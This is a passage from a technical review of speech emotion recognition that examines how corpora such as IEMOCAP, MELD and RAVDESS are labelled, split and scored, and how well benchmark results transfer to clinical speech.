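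Clinical coders would not do much better with such a short clip. Vocal Quality Patterns requires at least two seconds of speech, and five for the report pattern, so a coder would have to mark "I'm fine" as not codable unless it was part of a longer stretch. Pascual-Leone and Greenberg usually require two consecutive statements indicating the same state, and they assume the client is not avoiding the emotion. The therapist has more information but might still be wrong, since the second patient may just have slept badly.

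### Uses for coarse categories

A short list of emotions may still be good enough for some purposes. Pascual-Leone and Greenberg treat emotion words as a rough guide before they consider the client's voice and the meaning of what the client says. A program could do the rough sorting and leave voice and meaning to a person.

Emotion labels would work best for searching recordings. Suppose a supervisor wants to review the angry moments in a session with 300 client utterances, 15 of them angry. If a program finds 12 of these and wrongly flags 30 others, less than a third of its flags are correct, but the supervisor has only 42 clips to check instead of 300. By listening to the clips and the speech around them, she can work out which contain self-criticism and which self-protection. But she will miss three angry moments, and these are likely to be the ones in which the client was holding back.

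A persistently flat voice may be useful in screening. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that recognising emotion can be an intermediate step towards detecting mood disorders. In one study they describe, a model trained to tell happy speech from sad gave people with depression a 0.70 probability of sounding sad, compared with 0.25 for patients in remission and about 0.23 for healthy people. The study had only 40 patients, and the confidence intervals for depression (0.38 to 0.90) and remission (0.07 to 0.58) overlap. Such a screening program would not need to distinguish grief from shame, provided a clinician interviewed everyone it flagged.

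## Short clips and the course of a conversation

A model trained on these corpora usually receives a few seconds of speech at a time and classifies each clip separately, whereas a therapist may listen to a patient for fifty minutes.

### Clip length

IEMOCAP's turns last 4.5 seconds on average. Busso and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the emotion does not change within such a short turn, for example from frustration to anger. Even when a rater chose two emotions for a turn, the labels do not show which came first.

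MELD's utterances are even shorter, averaging 3.59 seconds and about eight words. Poria and colleagues report that about 42% of them have fewer than five words, and that "yeah", "okay" and "no" can express quite different emotions depending on the conversation. RAVDESS clips run from 2.99 to 5.31 seconds, according to *Multimodal emotion recognition using hybrid deep feature fusion under speaker-independent evaluation*, but part of that is silence. Major and Chatterjee found that speech starts about one second into each clip and ends by the fourth second, so the seven-syllable sentences take about three seconds at most.

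Patients tend to speak for longer. In the CBT-Audio dataset, which uses educational role-plays and case demonstrations rather than sessions with real patients, the patient's turns average 14.6 seconds, with a median of 9.8. Some of the difference comes from how researchers cut the recordings. Hu and colleagues joined stretches of patient speech less than five seconds apart and dropped turns shorter than two seconds, whereas Busso and colleagues split up longer speeches. Even so, a constant emotion is harder to assume over 15 seconds. A patient can describe her week in a level voice and then be close to tears when she mentions her daughter.

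MELD gives a rough idea of how fast labels can change. Of the 9,989 lines in its training set, about 7,200 follow an earlier line by the same character in the same dialogue, and in 4,003 of those, more than half, the label is different. Sitcom characters are probably more volatile than most patients, and some of the changes must come from disagreement among raters. But a long turn could easily contain more than one emotion.

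### The effect of context on raters

IEMOCAP's raters knew the earlier turns of the conversation, which are missing when a model is given a single clip. If a character says "Fine" after someone breaks a promise, a rater may choose "anger" partly because of the broken promise. A model given only that word has to detect the anger from the voice alone. RAVDESS doesn't have this mismatch because its sentences aren't part of a conversation.

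Context can also make speech seem less emotional. Goudbeek and Nilsenová (2011), in *Context and priming effects in the recognition of emotion*, describe an experiment by Cauldwell in which people judged the phrase "What do you mean" angry far more often when they heard it alone than when they heard it within a conversation between a father and son. A program given isolated clips might similarly mislabel a brusque patient as angry.

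Goudbeek and Nilsenová's experiment used short exchanges in which a woman asked a question and a man gave a neutral answer. They changed the speed and loudness of the question but kept the answer the same. Listeners aged 18 to 25 called the answer neutral 42% to 52% of the time, depending on how the question sounded, while those aged 60 to 85 did so 66% to 74% of the time. The speed of the question had a significant effect, but its loudness did not. The published percentages do not include responses to the unaltered question, so it is unclear how often listeners would have heard emotion in the answer anyway.

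Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, compared ratings with and without context on a larger scale. They used the MuSE monologues, which include self-ratings from the 28 speakers, and cut them into 2,574 utterances. One group of online workers heard the utterances of a monologue in order, and the other heard utterances from all the speakers in random order. Eight workers in each group rated each utterance.

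The in-order ratings were significantly closer to the speakers' own, but the average gap shrank by only 3% to 8%, depending on the scale and on whether the speaker was in the middle of exams. Although the in-order ratings were closer, the workers agreed with one another slightly less on them, perhaps because context influences people differently.

Jaiswal and colleagues also trained models on both sets of ratings. Given one utterance at a time, a model predicted valence better when the raters had also lacked context, with an error of 1.13 compared with 1.20. For activation, the error was lower with the in-order ratings, but not significantly. Adding four earlier utterances reduced the error by 10.5% for in-order activation ratings, 4.4% for random-order activation ratings, and about 8% for both sets of valence ratings. The recordings were monologues, so the context never included another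 person's speech.

### Models that use earlier turns

Some models, including DialogueRNN, which Poria and colleagues tested on MELD, are designed to follow a conversation. DialogueRNN has three linked neural networks. The first updates a summary of the conversation after each utterance. The second keeps a separate record for each speaker and updates it when that person speaks, using the new utterance, the previous record and the most relevant parts of the summary. The third uses the updated record to predict the emotion. If a character answers an insult with "Great", the model can take account of the insult and of how that character was already feeling.

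On MELD transcripts, DialogueRNN, which uses context, had an F-score of 57.0 out of 100, modestly higher than the 55.0 of a model without context. The two models also differ in other ways, so context may not account for the whole difference. DialogueRNN detected 66% of the places where a character's emotion changed, but identified the new emotion correctly in only 37%. It also used later lines in the dialogue, which would be possible when analysing a recorded session but not during a live one.

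Audio language models can take earlier turns as part of their instructions. In CBT-Audio, the models received the three previous patient and therapist turns only as text. This text could show that a patient had just mentioned a divorce, but not that her voice had become quieter since then.

### Language models with the full dialogue

If missing context were the main problem, a language model given all the preceding dialogue should do well. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* tested four models with no special training for the task on transcripts from MELD, EmoryNLP and DailyDialog (everyday conversations between two people). For each utterance, the models received all the earlier turns with the speakers' names and output one emotion label.

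On MELD, the F-scores were 0.70 to 0.72 for neutral utterances but only 0.25 to 0.33 for fear and 0.24 to 0.40 for disgust. Fear scored lower still on DailyDialog, at 0.12 to 0.16. One model, Qwen-32B, scored zero for joy on MELD but above 0.5 for the equivalent emotions in the other two corpora, so the zero may come from mismatched label names rather than the model failing to recognise joy.

The researchers looked for patterns in 300 wrong answers, then used simple rules to search for them in the full test sets. In DailyDialog, utterances with exclamation marks or negations such as "don't" had the highest error rates, at around 45% to 50%. The models made fewer errors on short replies. The study did not test the effect of changing those words or removing the earlier turns, so it does not show whether the models relied on punctuation and individual words. Exclamation marks are also probably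 more common in emotional utterances, which the models misclassified more often than neutral ones.

The study attributes much of the problem to the labels. Raters relabelled 200 utterances from each of these corpora and from IEMOCAP. The five labels agreed strongly in only 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral. Average pairwise kappa was 0.14 for EmoryNLP and 0.29 for DailyDialog. The values for MELD and IEMOCAP are identical to those in the original papers, which used different raters and many more utterances, so they may not be new measurements. In EmoryNLP, the utterances that raters disagreed on often had no emotion words and either an unclear purpose or several purposes.

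Eight language models scored between 70% and 97% when any emotion that at least one person had chosen counted as correct. This test is generous because if five people choose three different emotions from a list of seven, a random guess has a 43% chance of matching one of them. The models still tended to miss fear and disgust, usually choosing a more common emotion instead. Ambiguous labels may therefore explain many of the errors, but a clinic could not rely on these models to notice fear, even with a full transcript.

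The study proposes asking a language model whether each emotion, taken one at a time, is plausible in context, so that several can be correct. Agreement with the human labels ranged by model from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.56 on MELD and from 0.32 to 0.49 on IEMOCAP.

### Continuous ratings

Raters can record how an emotion changes as they listen, instead of labelling separate clips. In MSP-Conversation, a corpus of podcast conversations, raters heard excerpts lasting three to seven minutes and moved a joystick to show the speaker's valence, activation or dominance at each moment. Some of the same speech is in MSP-Podcast, where raters heard segments of up to 11 seconds in random order and gave each one a single score from 1 to 7.

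Martinez-Lucas, Lin and Busso (2022), in *Analyzing Continuous-Time and Sentence-Level Annotations for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared the two methods on 2,884 shared segments. They condensed each rater's joystick readings into one value per segment, for example by averaging them, and tried several adjustments for the few seconds raters take to react. The table gives the best results for the continuous ratings. It shows agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha and model scores as concordance correlation coefficients, both of which have a perfect score of 1.

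| Scale | Correlation between the two methods | Rater agreement, whole clip | Rater agreement, continuous | Model score, whole clip | Model score, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Valence | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Dominance | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The correlations mean that the two kinds of rating share between 18% and 31% of their variation. They often rank segments similarly but are far from interchangeable. Continuous ratings also reached the ends of the scale less often.

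For valence, continuous rating worked better than whole-clip rating. Raters agreed more, and models predicted the ratings better, although still poorly. Even the worst of the many adjustments gave a model score of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for whole-clip ratings, so the advantage does not depend on picking the best one. For activation and dominance, whole-clip ratings did better on both measures. Part of the gap in agreement may come from the scales, since two people are much more likely to choose the same number from seven options than from a range of −100 to 100.

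Context may help explain the result for valence, because a listener who has heard the previous three minutes can better tell whether a remark is bitter or affectionate. But Martinez-Lucas and colleagues found that context was not the only cause. They compared segments from the first minute, when raters had little context, with segments from after the third minute. The two methods gave different valence ratings for both sets of segments, and the difference was only slightly larger for the later set. The methods also used different raters, and the whole-clip raters had time to think and had to name an emotion. A fairer test would add a third group of raters who rated whole clips in order.

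Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *MSP-Conversation* with 12,555 shared segments and found similar correlations of 0.53 for activation, 0.46 for valence and 0.44 for dominance. They also trained models to predict the continuous ratings from sound. The best concordance on one test set was 0.68 for valence and 0.67 for activation, and on another it was 0.59 and 0.49. Models can therefore follow listeners' impressions of a podcast conversation fairly well, but nobody asked the speakers how they felt.

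Continuous rating is slow and tiring, and the 2026 corpus needed at least six raters for each scale. The researchers shifted every rating by the same three seconds to allow for reaction time. Individual raters will be faster or slower, so the averaged ratings may blur or misplace a reaction that lasts only a second or two.

### What a therapist needs from time

Therapists adjust what they do as a patient's emotional state shifts, but Hu and colleagues knew of no earlier study of turn-by-turn changes in distress within a session of cognitive behavioural therapy. A sequence of emotion labels would record such changes poorly. If a patient is irritated after ten minutes and shouting after twenty, "anger" is correct both times, whereas a rating of intensity would show the rise.

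Mistakes on single clips can also look like changes in the patient. Suppose a patient stays sad through two successive utterances and a program labels 70% of utterances correctly. If its errors are independent, it will label both correctly only 49% of the time, so it could report a false change of emotion in about half of such pairs. Averaging over several minutes would reduce this problem but also hide brief reactions.

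A therapist also needs to know when a patient departs from her usual way of speaking. Major and Chatterjee compared each RAVDESS actor's emotional sentences with that actor's neutral ones, and found how much people differ even when they perform the same task. For average loudness at normal intensity, emotion and the other planned features of the recordings explained 51% of the variation. Allowing for differences in how each actor expressed each emotion raised this to 85%.

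RAVDESS provides neutral recordings of every actor, but a clinic would have to work out what is normal for each patient. If a patient has been low all day, a program that uses the current session's average as her baseline will cancel out the change that matters. Recordings from earlier sessions would make a better baseline, provided the microphone and room were similar.

A program needs the therapist's words as well as the patient's, in order and with their timing, to judge how a patient responds to an intervention. Cutting speech into clips can remove some of this information. IEMOCAP does not mark short listening sounds such as "mmhh" as turns, and MSP-Podcast excludes segments in which people talk over each other. Clips may also leave out the silence between two turns, yet Hu and colleagues point out that a long pause before answering a difficult question can be a sign of avoidance.

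Suppose a therapist asks about a patient's father, and the patient is silent for six seconds, says "He was fine" and changes the subject. Two clips from this exchange, labelled separately, might both be "neutral". A program that also had the timing and the therapist's question could mark the moment for review, but the program could not determine whether the question caused the reaction. It also could not determine whether a rise in distress was a setback, because some therapies deliberately bring up painful feelings.

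## How the corpora became benchmarks

A corpus becomes a benchmark when research groups test their models on it and compare the scores. IEMOCAP has no official test set, so each group decides which emotions to include, which speakers to test on and how to count correct answers. Together, these decisions lowered one model's score from 81% to 64%.

### Choosing the emotions

*Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers use IEMOCAP. Most researchers keep only the turns labelled neutral, sad, angry, happy or excited, and merge happy with excited because the two sound alike. That cuts the corpus from 10,039 turns to 5,531: 1,708 neutral, 1,636 happy, and about 1,100 each for angry and sad.

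This choice removes the turns with no winning label, the few examples of fear and disgust, and the many examples of frustration. *When Audio and Video Mislead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that includes frustration and has 7,380 turns, so 1,849 turns must be labeled frustration, more than are labeled neutral. Testing a model on the usual four emotions doesn't measure whether it can distinguish frustration from anger, which IEMOCAP's raters often found hard. This could matter in a clinic, where patients are probably frustrated more often than angry.

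A few researchers narrow the test further by dropping the happy turns and keeping only the excited ones. Others use only the improvised scenes. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of emergency calls, did this because raters agreed more often on those scenes. Clearer labels probably make the test easier. Antoniou and colleagues list two models with separate results for each half of the corpus, and both scored about ten points higher on the improvised scenes (76% and 81%) than on the plays (66% and 71%).

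### Choosing the speakers

The simplest way to make a test set is to shuffle all the turns and set some aside. Every actor then appears in both training and test. In a speaker-independent test, researchers instead train the model on some actors and test it on others. With IEMOCAP, they usually hold out one pair of actors at a time, or one actor at a time, and average the results.

Four models in the reviewed papers have published results both for turns shuffled between training and test sets and for actors absent from training. Their accuracy was 81.0%, 79.6%, 77.5% and 75.5% with shuffled turns, but 74.2%, 73.0%, 71.0% and 68.6% with unfamiliar actors. According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), half of earlier IEMOCAP studies shuffled the turns.

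Antoniou and colleagues recommend holding out one actor at a time, but this may not be enough. *EMO-SUPERB* points out that a segment of one person's speech often contains some of the partner's, so training data from one actor may include the other's voice. Holding out the pair solves this problem, but the pairs all performed the same plays, so the training data can still include a test line spoken by another actor.

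GLAM is the model whose score fell from 81% to 64%. Its developers reported 81.2% on improvised scenes, with the turns shuffled and the happy ones excluded, and 73.7% when they added the scripted plays. Antoniou and colleagues retrained it with the merged happy category and tested it on actors who weren't in the training data, and it scored 63.8%. They attribute the drop to the happy turns, but the change of speakers probably contributed.

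### Choosing a measure

Overall accuracy gives every clip the same weight, while average recall gives every emotion the same weight.

The F1 score for one emotion combines recall (R), the share of its clips that the model finds, with precision (P), the share of the model's answers for that emotion that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to how many clips each emotion has. Macro-F1 gives every emotion the same weight.

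Papers use "weighted accuracy" for two different measures. Antoniou and colleagues, like many speech researchers, use it for overall accuracy, in which common emotions carry more weight, and call average recall "unweighted accuracy". Other papers use "weighted accuracy" for average recall, which is adjusted so that every emotion counts equally. Kim and colleagues call average recall "balanced accuracy". Readers have to check the formulas to compare two papers.

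The choice of measure matters most when one emotion dominates the test. The table below gives invented results for 100 clips, half of them neutral. Program A labels every clip "neutral". Program B is designed to distinguish the emotions, and labels 30 clips "neutral", 26 "happy", 26 "angry" and 18 "sad".

| | Clips | Program A, correct | Program B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 50 | 24 |
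| Happy | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Angry | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Sad | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | 50% | 49% |
| **Average recall** | | 25% | 49.5% |
| **Weighted F1** | | 33% | 51% |

Program A has the higher overall accuracy, although it has never detected an emotion. Weighted F1 ranks the two programs sensibly, but A still gets a third of the maximum score.

MELD's real test set is almost as lopsided. Poria and colleagues report 1,256 neutral lines out of 2,610, so a program that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 48.1%, a weighted F1 of 31.3% and an average recall of 14.3%. Some serious systems do little better. *MVFA* (2026) reports 47.2% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 35.4% for a model that uses sound and picture without the transcript. Two of the three models that Kim and colleagues tested, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o 2.6, had accuracies of only 41% and 43% even with the transcript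 and the sound. But their weighted F1 scores were about 40% and 43%, so they recognised some emotions that the always-neutral program would miss.

### Repeated takes in RAVDESS

RAVDESS has the same number of clips for every emotion except neutral, so guessing the most common label gets only 13% right. But splitting the clips at random inflates test scores far more than in IEMOCAP, because each actor recorded every sentence twice in every version, and one take often ends up in the training set and the other in the test set.

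Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the effect by rebuilding seven published models and testing each twice, once with shuffled clips and once with unfamiliar actors. The table gives their RAVDESS results. The first row averages three similar networks, for which the original paper reported 94%.

| Model | Altered copies of clips added before the split? | Accuracy, same actors | Accuracy, new actors |
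|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Yes | 83% | 39% |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 92% | 55% |
| Recurrent network | No | 74% | 52% |
| Vision transformer | No | 52% | 39% |
| wav2vec 2.0, pretrained | No | 85% | 71% |

Researchers often enlarge a small training set with altered copies, which are clips with added noise or a changed pitch or speed. If they make the copies before they split the data, a test clip can have several near-duplicates in training. The models trained with such copies lost 36 to 45 points when tested on new actors, and the others lost 14 to 22. The networks also differ in other ways, so the copies may not explain the whole difference.

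Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance comes from recognising the speaker. That seems too simple, because every RAVDESS actor performs every emotion, so the speaker's identity alone doesn't predict the label. More likely, the models match a test clip to the same actor's other take, or to an altered copy of the clip itself.

In depression detection, a speaker's identity can reveal the label, since all of a person's clips usually have the same label, depressed or healthy. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) found that accuracy also falls substantially when the test speakers were not in the training data. Features that revealed almost nothing about who was speaking gave an accuracy of 62% to 67%.

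Information about the test speakers can also affect results in less obvious ways. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained and tested on different actors scored 75.7% on RAVDESS. The score rose to 84.3% when each actor's features were adjusted to that actor's own average, calculated partly from test recordings. A clinic with earlier recordings of a patient could make a similar adjustment, but those recordings would not be spread evenly over eight emotions, as they are in RAVDESS.

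All 24 RAVDESS actors say the same two sentences, so a model tested on new actors is still tested on the words it was trained on. Its score therefore gives little evidence about how it would perform on speech with different words.

### Solving MELD from the transcript

The wording in MELD varies, and it reveals a lot about the speaker's emotion. The table compares scores from the transcript alone with scores after sound, and in one case video, was added. The first two systems, from *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025) and *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025), were trained on MELD. Kim and colleagues, and Jing and Laban (2026) in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested the other two, which are general-purpose models with no special training for the task.

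| System | Measure | Transcript alone | With sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* | Weighted F1 | 66.1 | 67.8 (and picture) |
| *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* | Weighted F1 | 57.9 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-audio (Jing and Laban) | Accuracy | 59.7 | 58.0 |

In the first system, sound alone scored 47.3. The transcript thus accounts for most of the performance in all four cases, and adding sound changes the score by −1.7 to +4.2 points. The two trained systems gained more from added sound on IEMOCAP, where one rose from 66.0 with text alone to 72.6 with both.

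Qwen2.5-Omni's small gain on MELD could be due to chance. Its average recall fell from 44.0% to 42.4%, so the extra correct answers came mainly from common emotions. To test whether the model was using the sound at all, Kim and colleagues also gave it the picture, then replaced the sound with that of a line from another dialogue. The model changed 15% of its answers, and accuracy fell from 62.8% to 59.0%. It was clearly responding to the sound, but perhaps to the words rather than the tone.

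GPT-audio's result may understate how much the voice helps. Jing and Laban left out about a fifth of MELD's test lines because those lines contained no words from the emotion lexicon they used. These were typically short replies such as "Okay", for which tone should matter most.

A model can therefore score well on MELD largely by reading comedy dialogue. The same skill would help with a patient who says she is terrified, but not with one who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice.

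### Audio language models in 2026

In VoxEmo, Zhang and colleagues tested two models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 corpora, 28 of them acted. Both models are open and have about seven billion parameters. The middle column of the table gives the best accuracy that either model reached under any of five instructions, with no further training. The last column gives Qwen2-Audio's accuracy after training on part of the same corpus.

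| Corpus | Always the most common emotion | Best without further training | Qwen2-Audio after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 13% | 72.4% | 90.8% |
| IEMOCAP, four emotions | 31% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
| MELD | 48% | 50.2% | 56.3% |

The RAVDESS figure of 90.8% comes from testing on actors who were not in the training data. After training, Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 averaged 66 on the acted corpora but only 40 on the seven corpora of less theatrical speech, which came from broadcasts, podcasts and online media. VoxEmo includes MELD in this second group.

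VoxEmo controls for much of what makes other scores hard to compare. Both models receive the same instructions and the same list of emotions, an unreadable answer counts as wrong, and most corpora have different speakers in training and test. The scores still depend heavily on the instructions. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on RAVDESS fell from 72% to 46% when it had to transcribe the sentence first. On MELD, Audio Flamingo 3 reached its 50.2% accuracy with the longest instruction. A plain question lowered its accuracy to 45% but raised its macro-F1 from 23 to 30.

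Zhang and colleagues could not control for the models' training data. Audio Flamingo 3's original training data included IEMOCAP and MELD, and Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed what Qwen2-Audio was trained on. The benchmark also provides little evidence about larger systems, because both models are small and use the same type of audio encoder.

For *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) made new recordings in May and June 2026, which are unlikely to be in the training data of the models they tested. Speakers performed each short script in three different emotions, so a model could not identify the emotion from the words alone. The 280 clips average 30 seconds, much longer than those in the older corpora. Each of the seven emotions has 40 clips, so always answering "neutral" scores only 14.3%.

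Six commercial and open systems averaged 35.1%, ranging from 27.9% for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 to 44.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The systems chose "neutral" for 45% of all clips, although only one clip in seven was neutral. They labelled 76% of the neutral clips correctly but only 15% of the fearful ones, and called nearly half of the fearful clips neutral. When they answered "fearful", they were right 78% of the time. A clinician could therefore take a "fearful" label fairly seriously, but could infer very little from its absence.

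These clips are acted too, and a single reviewer checked whether each performance matched the requested emotion. Debaupte and colleagues do not report how well ordinary listeners recognize the emotions, so the 44% is hard to judge. For comparison, RAVDESS listeners got 62% right from sound alone, but they heard different clips and had one more emotion to choose from.

### The benchmarks in health research

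In a survey published in April 2026, Wong and colleagues drew a random sample from 959 papers in well-known speech, language and machine-learning venues and read the 88 that were mainly about speech emotion recognition. IEMOCAP appeared in 40.9% of these, EMO-DB in 17.0% and RAVDESS in 9.1%. At least one paper with each common motive, from voice assistants to entertainment, used IEMOCAP. More than 90% of the papers using IEMOCAP used its emotion categories, and at most a fifth used any of its ratings on scales.

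Of the sixteen papers motivated by health care, eleven tested almost entirely on acted speech. Three used only recordings that the researchers had collected themselves, and two used SUSAS, a corpus of simulated and real stress. One person classified the motives and data for most of the 88 papers, so a second reader might change the figures slightly. *Mapping the Emotional Landscape of Speech with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate Khalifa University review of 51 studies of emotion in conversation, similarly reports that most used acted or scripted speech, which can inflate scores.

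Developers also use emotion corpora to train and evaluate audio language models. In a count published in May 2026, Hu and colleagues found that three of ten open models had documented emotion data in their training and five had been evaluated on emotion. The training figure may be too low, since developers do not always disclose their data. None of the emotion corpora involved came from therapy or other clinical conversation.

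Even a benchmark designed for medicine includes acted emotion. SpeechDx, by Bhalla and colleagues, has 27 tasks from 12 datasets, on conditions such as Parkinson's disease, aphasia and depression. It groups the tasks by the stage of speech production that each condition affects. The first stage is deciding what to say, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that depression and emotional problems both affect it, changing the rhythm, pitch and length of speech. They therefore use RAVDESS and IEMOCAP alongside a set of interviews with depression scores. They were also limited to datasets they could access, and emotion corpora are easier to share than recordings of patients.

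One of their results supports the decision. They trained simple classifiers to separate negative emotions from the rest in RAVDESS or IEMOCAP, then used them unchanged to separate depressed from healthy people in the interviews. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance. The best of these classifiers reached 0.74 to 0.75, while the best one trained on the interviews reached 0.65. Acted emotion may therefore be useful for detecting depression.

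The comparison is less striking than it looks. Bhalla and colleagues tried 12 audio models and reported the best for each pair of datasets, which favours lucky results. The score of 0.65 comes from only 56 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.82, so the true value could easily equal the others. A classifier that separates depressed from healthy people over a whole interview may also not detect when someone becomes upset during it.

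### What a shared test can establish

The usual defence of these benchmarks is that they make methods comparable. If every group recorded its own actors, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or easier recordings. Wong and colleagues value this comparability, and Antoniou and colleagues want more standardisation, with every IEMOCAP paper using the same four emotions and testing models on unfamiliar speakers.

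Results on a shared corpus are comparable only if everyone splits it the same way. EmoFormer scored higher than the wav2vec 2.0 model on shuffled RAVDESS clips (92% to 85%) but lower on new actors (55% to 71%). A group that relied on the first comparison would have chosen the worse model for new speakers, who include almost all patients.

If two models are trained on the same clips and tested on the same speakers with the same measure, a consistent difference between them shows that one is better at reproducing that corpus's labels. Small differences need caution because there are so few test speakers. The wav2vec 2.0 model's accuracy on RAVDESS had a standard deviation of almost eight points across groups of four test actors. But with new speakers it beat the other models by at least 15 points on each of the three acted corpora in the audit, RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE. That is fairly good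 evidence that pretraining on large amounts of ordinary speech helps a model cope with unfamiliar voices. A developer of clinical software could reasonably act on it, but couldn't use it to estimate how many frightened patients the software would miss.

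## What happens when a model meets different speech

The speech in a clinic will differ from the clips in these corpora. Researchers study the effect of such differences with cross-corpus tests, training a model on one corpus and testing it on another. Scores usually fall, sometimes to the level of guessing. Developers may be able to fix this without labelling new recordings, depending on how the new speech differs from the training speech.

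### Three kinds of change

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes three simple ways new data can differ from training data. In its notation, x is the input (here, the sound of a clip), y is its label and P is a probability.

P(x), the distribution of input sounds, changes when the speech differs from the training data. For example, a hospital microphone may pick up a ventilation fan, or the patients may be 80 years old, whereas the oldest RAVDESS actor was 33. If nothing else changes, the correct label for any given sound stays the same.

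P(y) changes when the emotions occur at different rates. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and infected people, then tested on the general population. Similarly, about 31% of the clips in the usual four-emotion version of IEMOCAP are neutral, whereas most speech in an outpatient consultation is neutral. In this kind of shift, each emotion sounds the same as before and only its frequency changes. According to *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023), this assumption suits cases in which the label causes the data, as diseases cause symptoms. Emotions plausibly affect the voice in the same way.

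P(y given x) changes when the same sound should get a different label. A soft, monotonous voice is often labeled "sad" in a corpus of actors, but it may be the everyday voice of a patient with Parkinson's disease. The correct label can also change if the training labels record the emotion listeners heard, but a psychiatrist wants to know what the patient feels.

Developers can correct for differences in how often each emotion occurs without new labels. They can sometimes correct for differences in how the speech sounds too, using unlabelled recordings from the clinic. To do this, they weight each training clip by P(x) in the clinic divided by P(x) in the training data, where P(x) is the probability of a clip with sound x. Clips that resemble the clinic's speech then count for more. But if the two kinds of speech have little in common, a few clips get very large weights and the rest have little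 effect on training.

Kouw and Loog consider adaptation impossible without labels from the new setting if P(y given x) has changed. Unlabelled recordings show which sounds patients make, but not which emotions they express. Real cases often combine several of these changes, which makes correction even harder.

### The effect of rarer emotions

Suppose a detector flags 70% of sad clips and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table shows its results on 1,000 clips from a corpus where sadness is common and 1,000 from a clinic where it is rare.

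| | 25% of clips are sad | 5% of clips are sad |
|---|---|---|
| Sad clips | 250 | 50 |
| Sad clips flagged | 175 | 35 |
| Other clips flagged | 75 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 175 of 250 (70%) | 35 of 130 (27%) |

The detector separates sad clips from others as well as before, but there are fewer sad clips to find and more others to flag by mistake. If s is the share of clips that are sad, the share of flags that are correct is 0.7s / (0.7s + 0.1(1 − s)).

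A clinic could estimate s from the share of clips the detector flags, without labelling any. That share is 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s), so if the detector flags 13% of clips, s is 5% and only about a quarter of the flags are correct. This works only if the 70% and 10% rates still hold for patients, and the clinic would need labelled clips to check that.

The correction also doesn't help the clinic find sad patients. Once the clinic allows for the lower rate, even a flagged clip is probably not sad, so a program that always chose the likelier label would never label a clip "sad".

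### Tests between acted corpora

Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained wav2vec 2.0 models on IEMOCAP and RAVDESS and tested each on the other corpus, using four emotions that both contain. The model trained on IEMOCAP was 37.8% accurate on RAVDESS, compared with 72.5% for a model trained on other RAVDESS actors. The model trained on RAVDESS was 50.0% accurate on IEMOCAP, compared with 67.1% for a model trained on IEMOCAP. The true drop on RAVDESS is probably larger, because the 72.5% comes from a harder test with all eight emotions.

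Accuracy can also fall within a single corpus. A model trained on IEMOCAP's scripted plays scored 51.3% on the corpus's improvised scenes, although the same ten actors performed both. Some of that loss may come from training on only half the corpus.

In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) compared eight pretrained speech models on five acted corpora in English, German, Spanish and Greek. They left each pretrained model unchanged and trained a small network to predict emotions from that model's output. The table shows accuracy for four of the models on the two English corpora. With five emotions, random guessing would be about 20% accurate.

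| Pretrained model | RAVDESS, trained on RAVDESS | RAVDESS, trained on CREMA-D | CREMA-D, trained on CREMA-D | CREMA-D, trained on RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 71.9% | 26.6% | 69.2% | 20.6% |
| WavLM | 80.7% | 32.3% | 71.4% | 33.3% |
| Whisper | 79.7% | 64.6% | 71.1% | 38.8% |
| TRILLsson | 96.4% | 72.4% | 79.7% | 62.2% |

RAVDESS and CREMA-D are very similar, since both consist of actors speaking fixed English sentences. Yet wav2vec 2.0's performance fell to about chance when it moved from one corpus to the other. TRILLsson did much better, probably because its developers designed it to represent how people speak rather than what they say. The choice of pretrained model can therefore matter as much as the choice of corpus.

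Phukan and colleagues describe splitting each corpus into five parts but do not mention keeping speakers separate. If the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data, the same-corpus scores may be too high, and part of each drop would come from testing on new speakers rather than on a new corpus.

TRILLsson also transferred well between languages. It scored 80.0% on the German corpus EMO-DB after training on RAVDESS, and 91.1% after training on a Greek corpus. Actors in different countries seem to portray emotions in similar ways, but this is weak evidence about people who are not acting.

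### Podcasts and service calls

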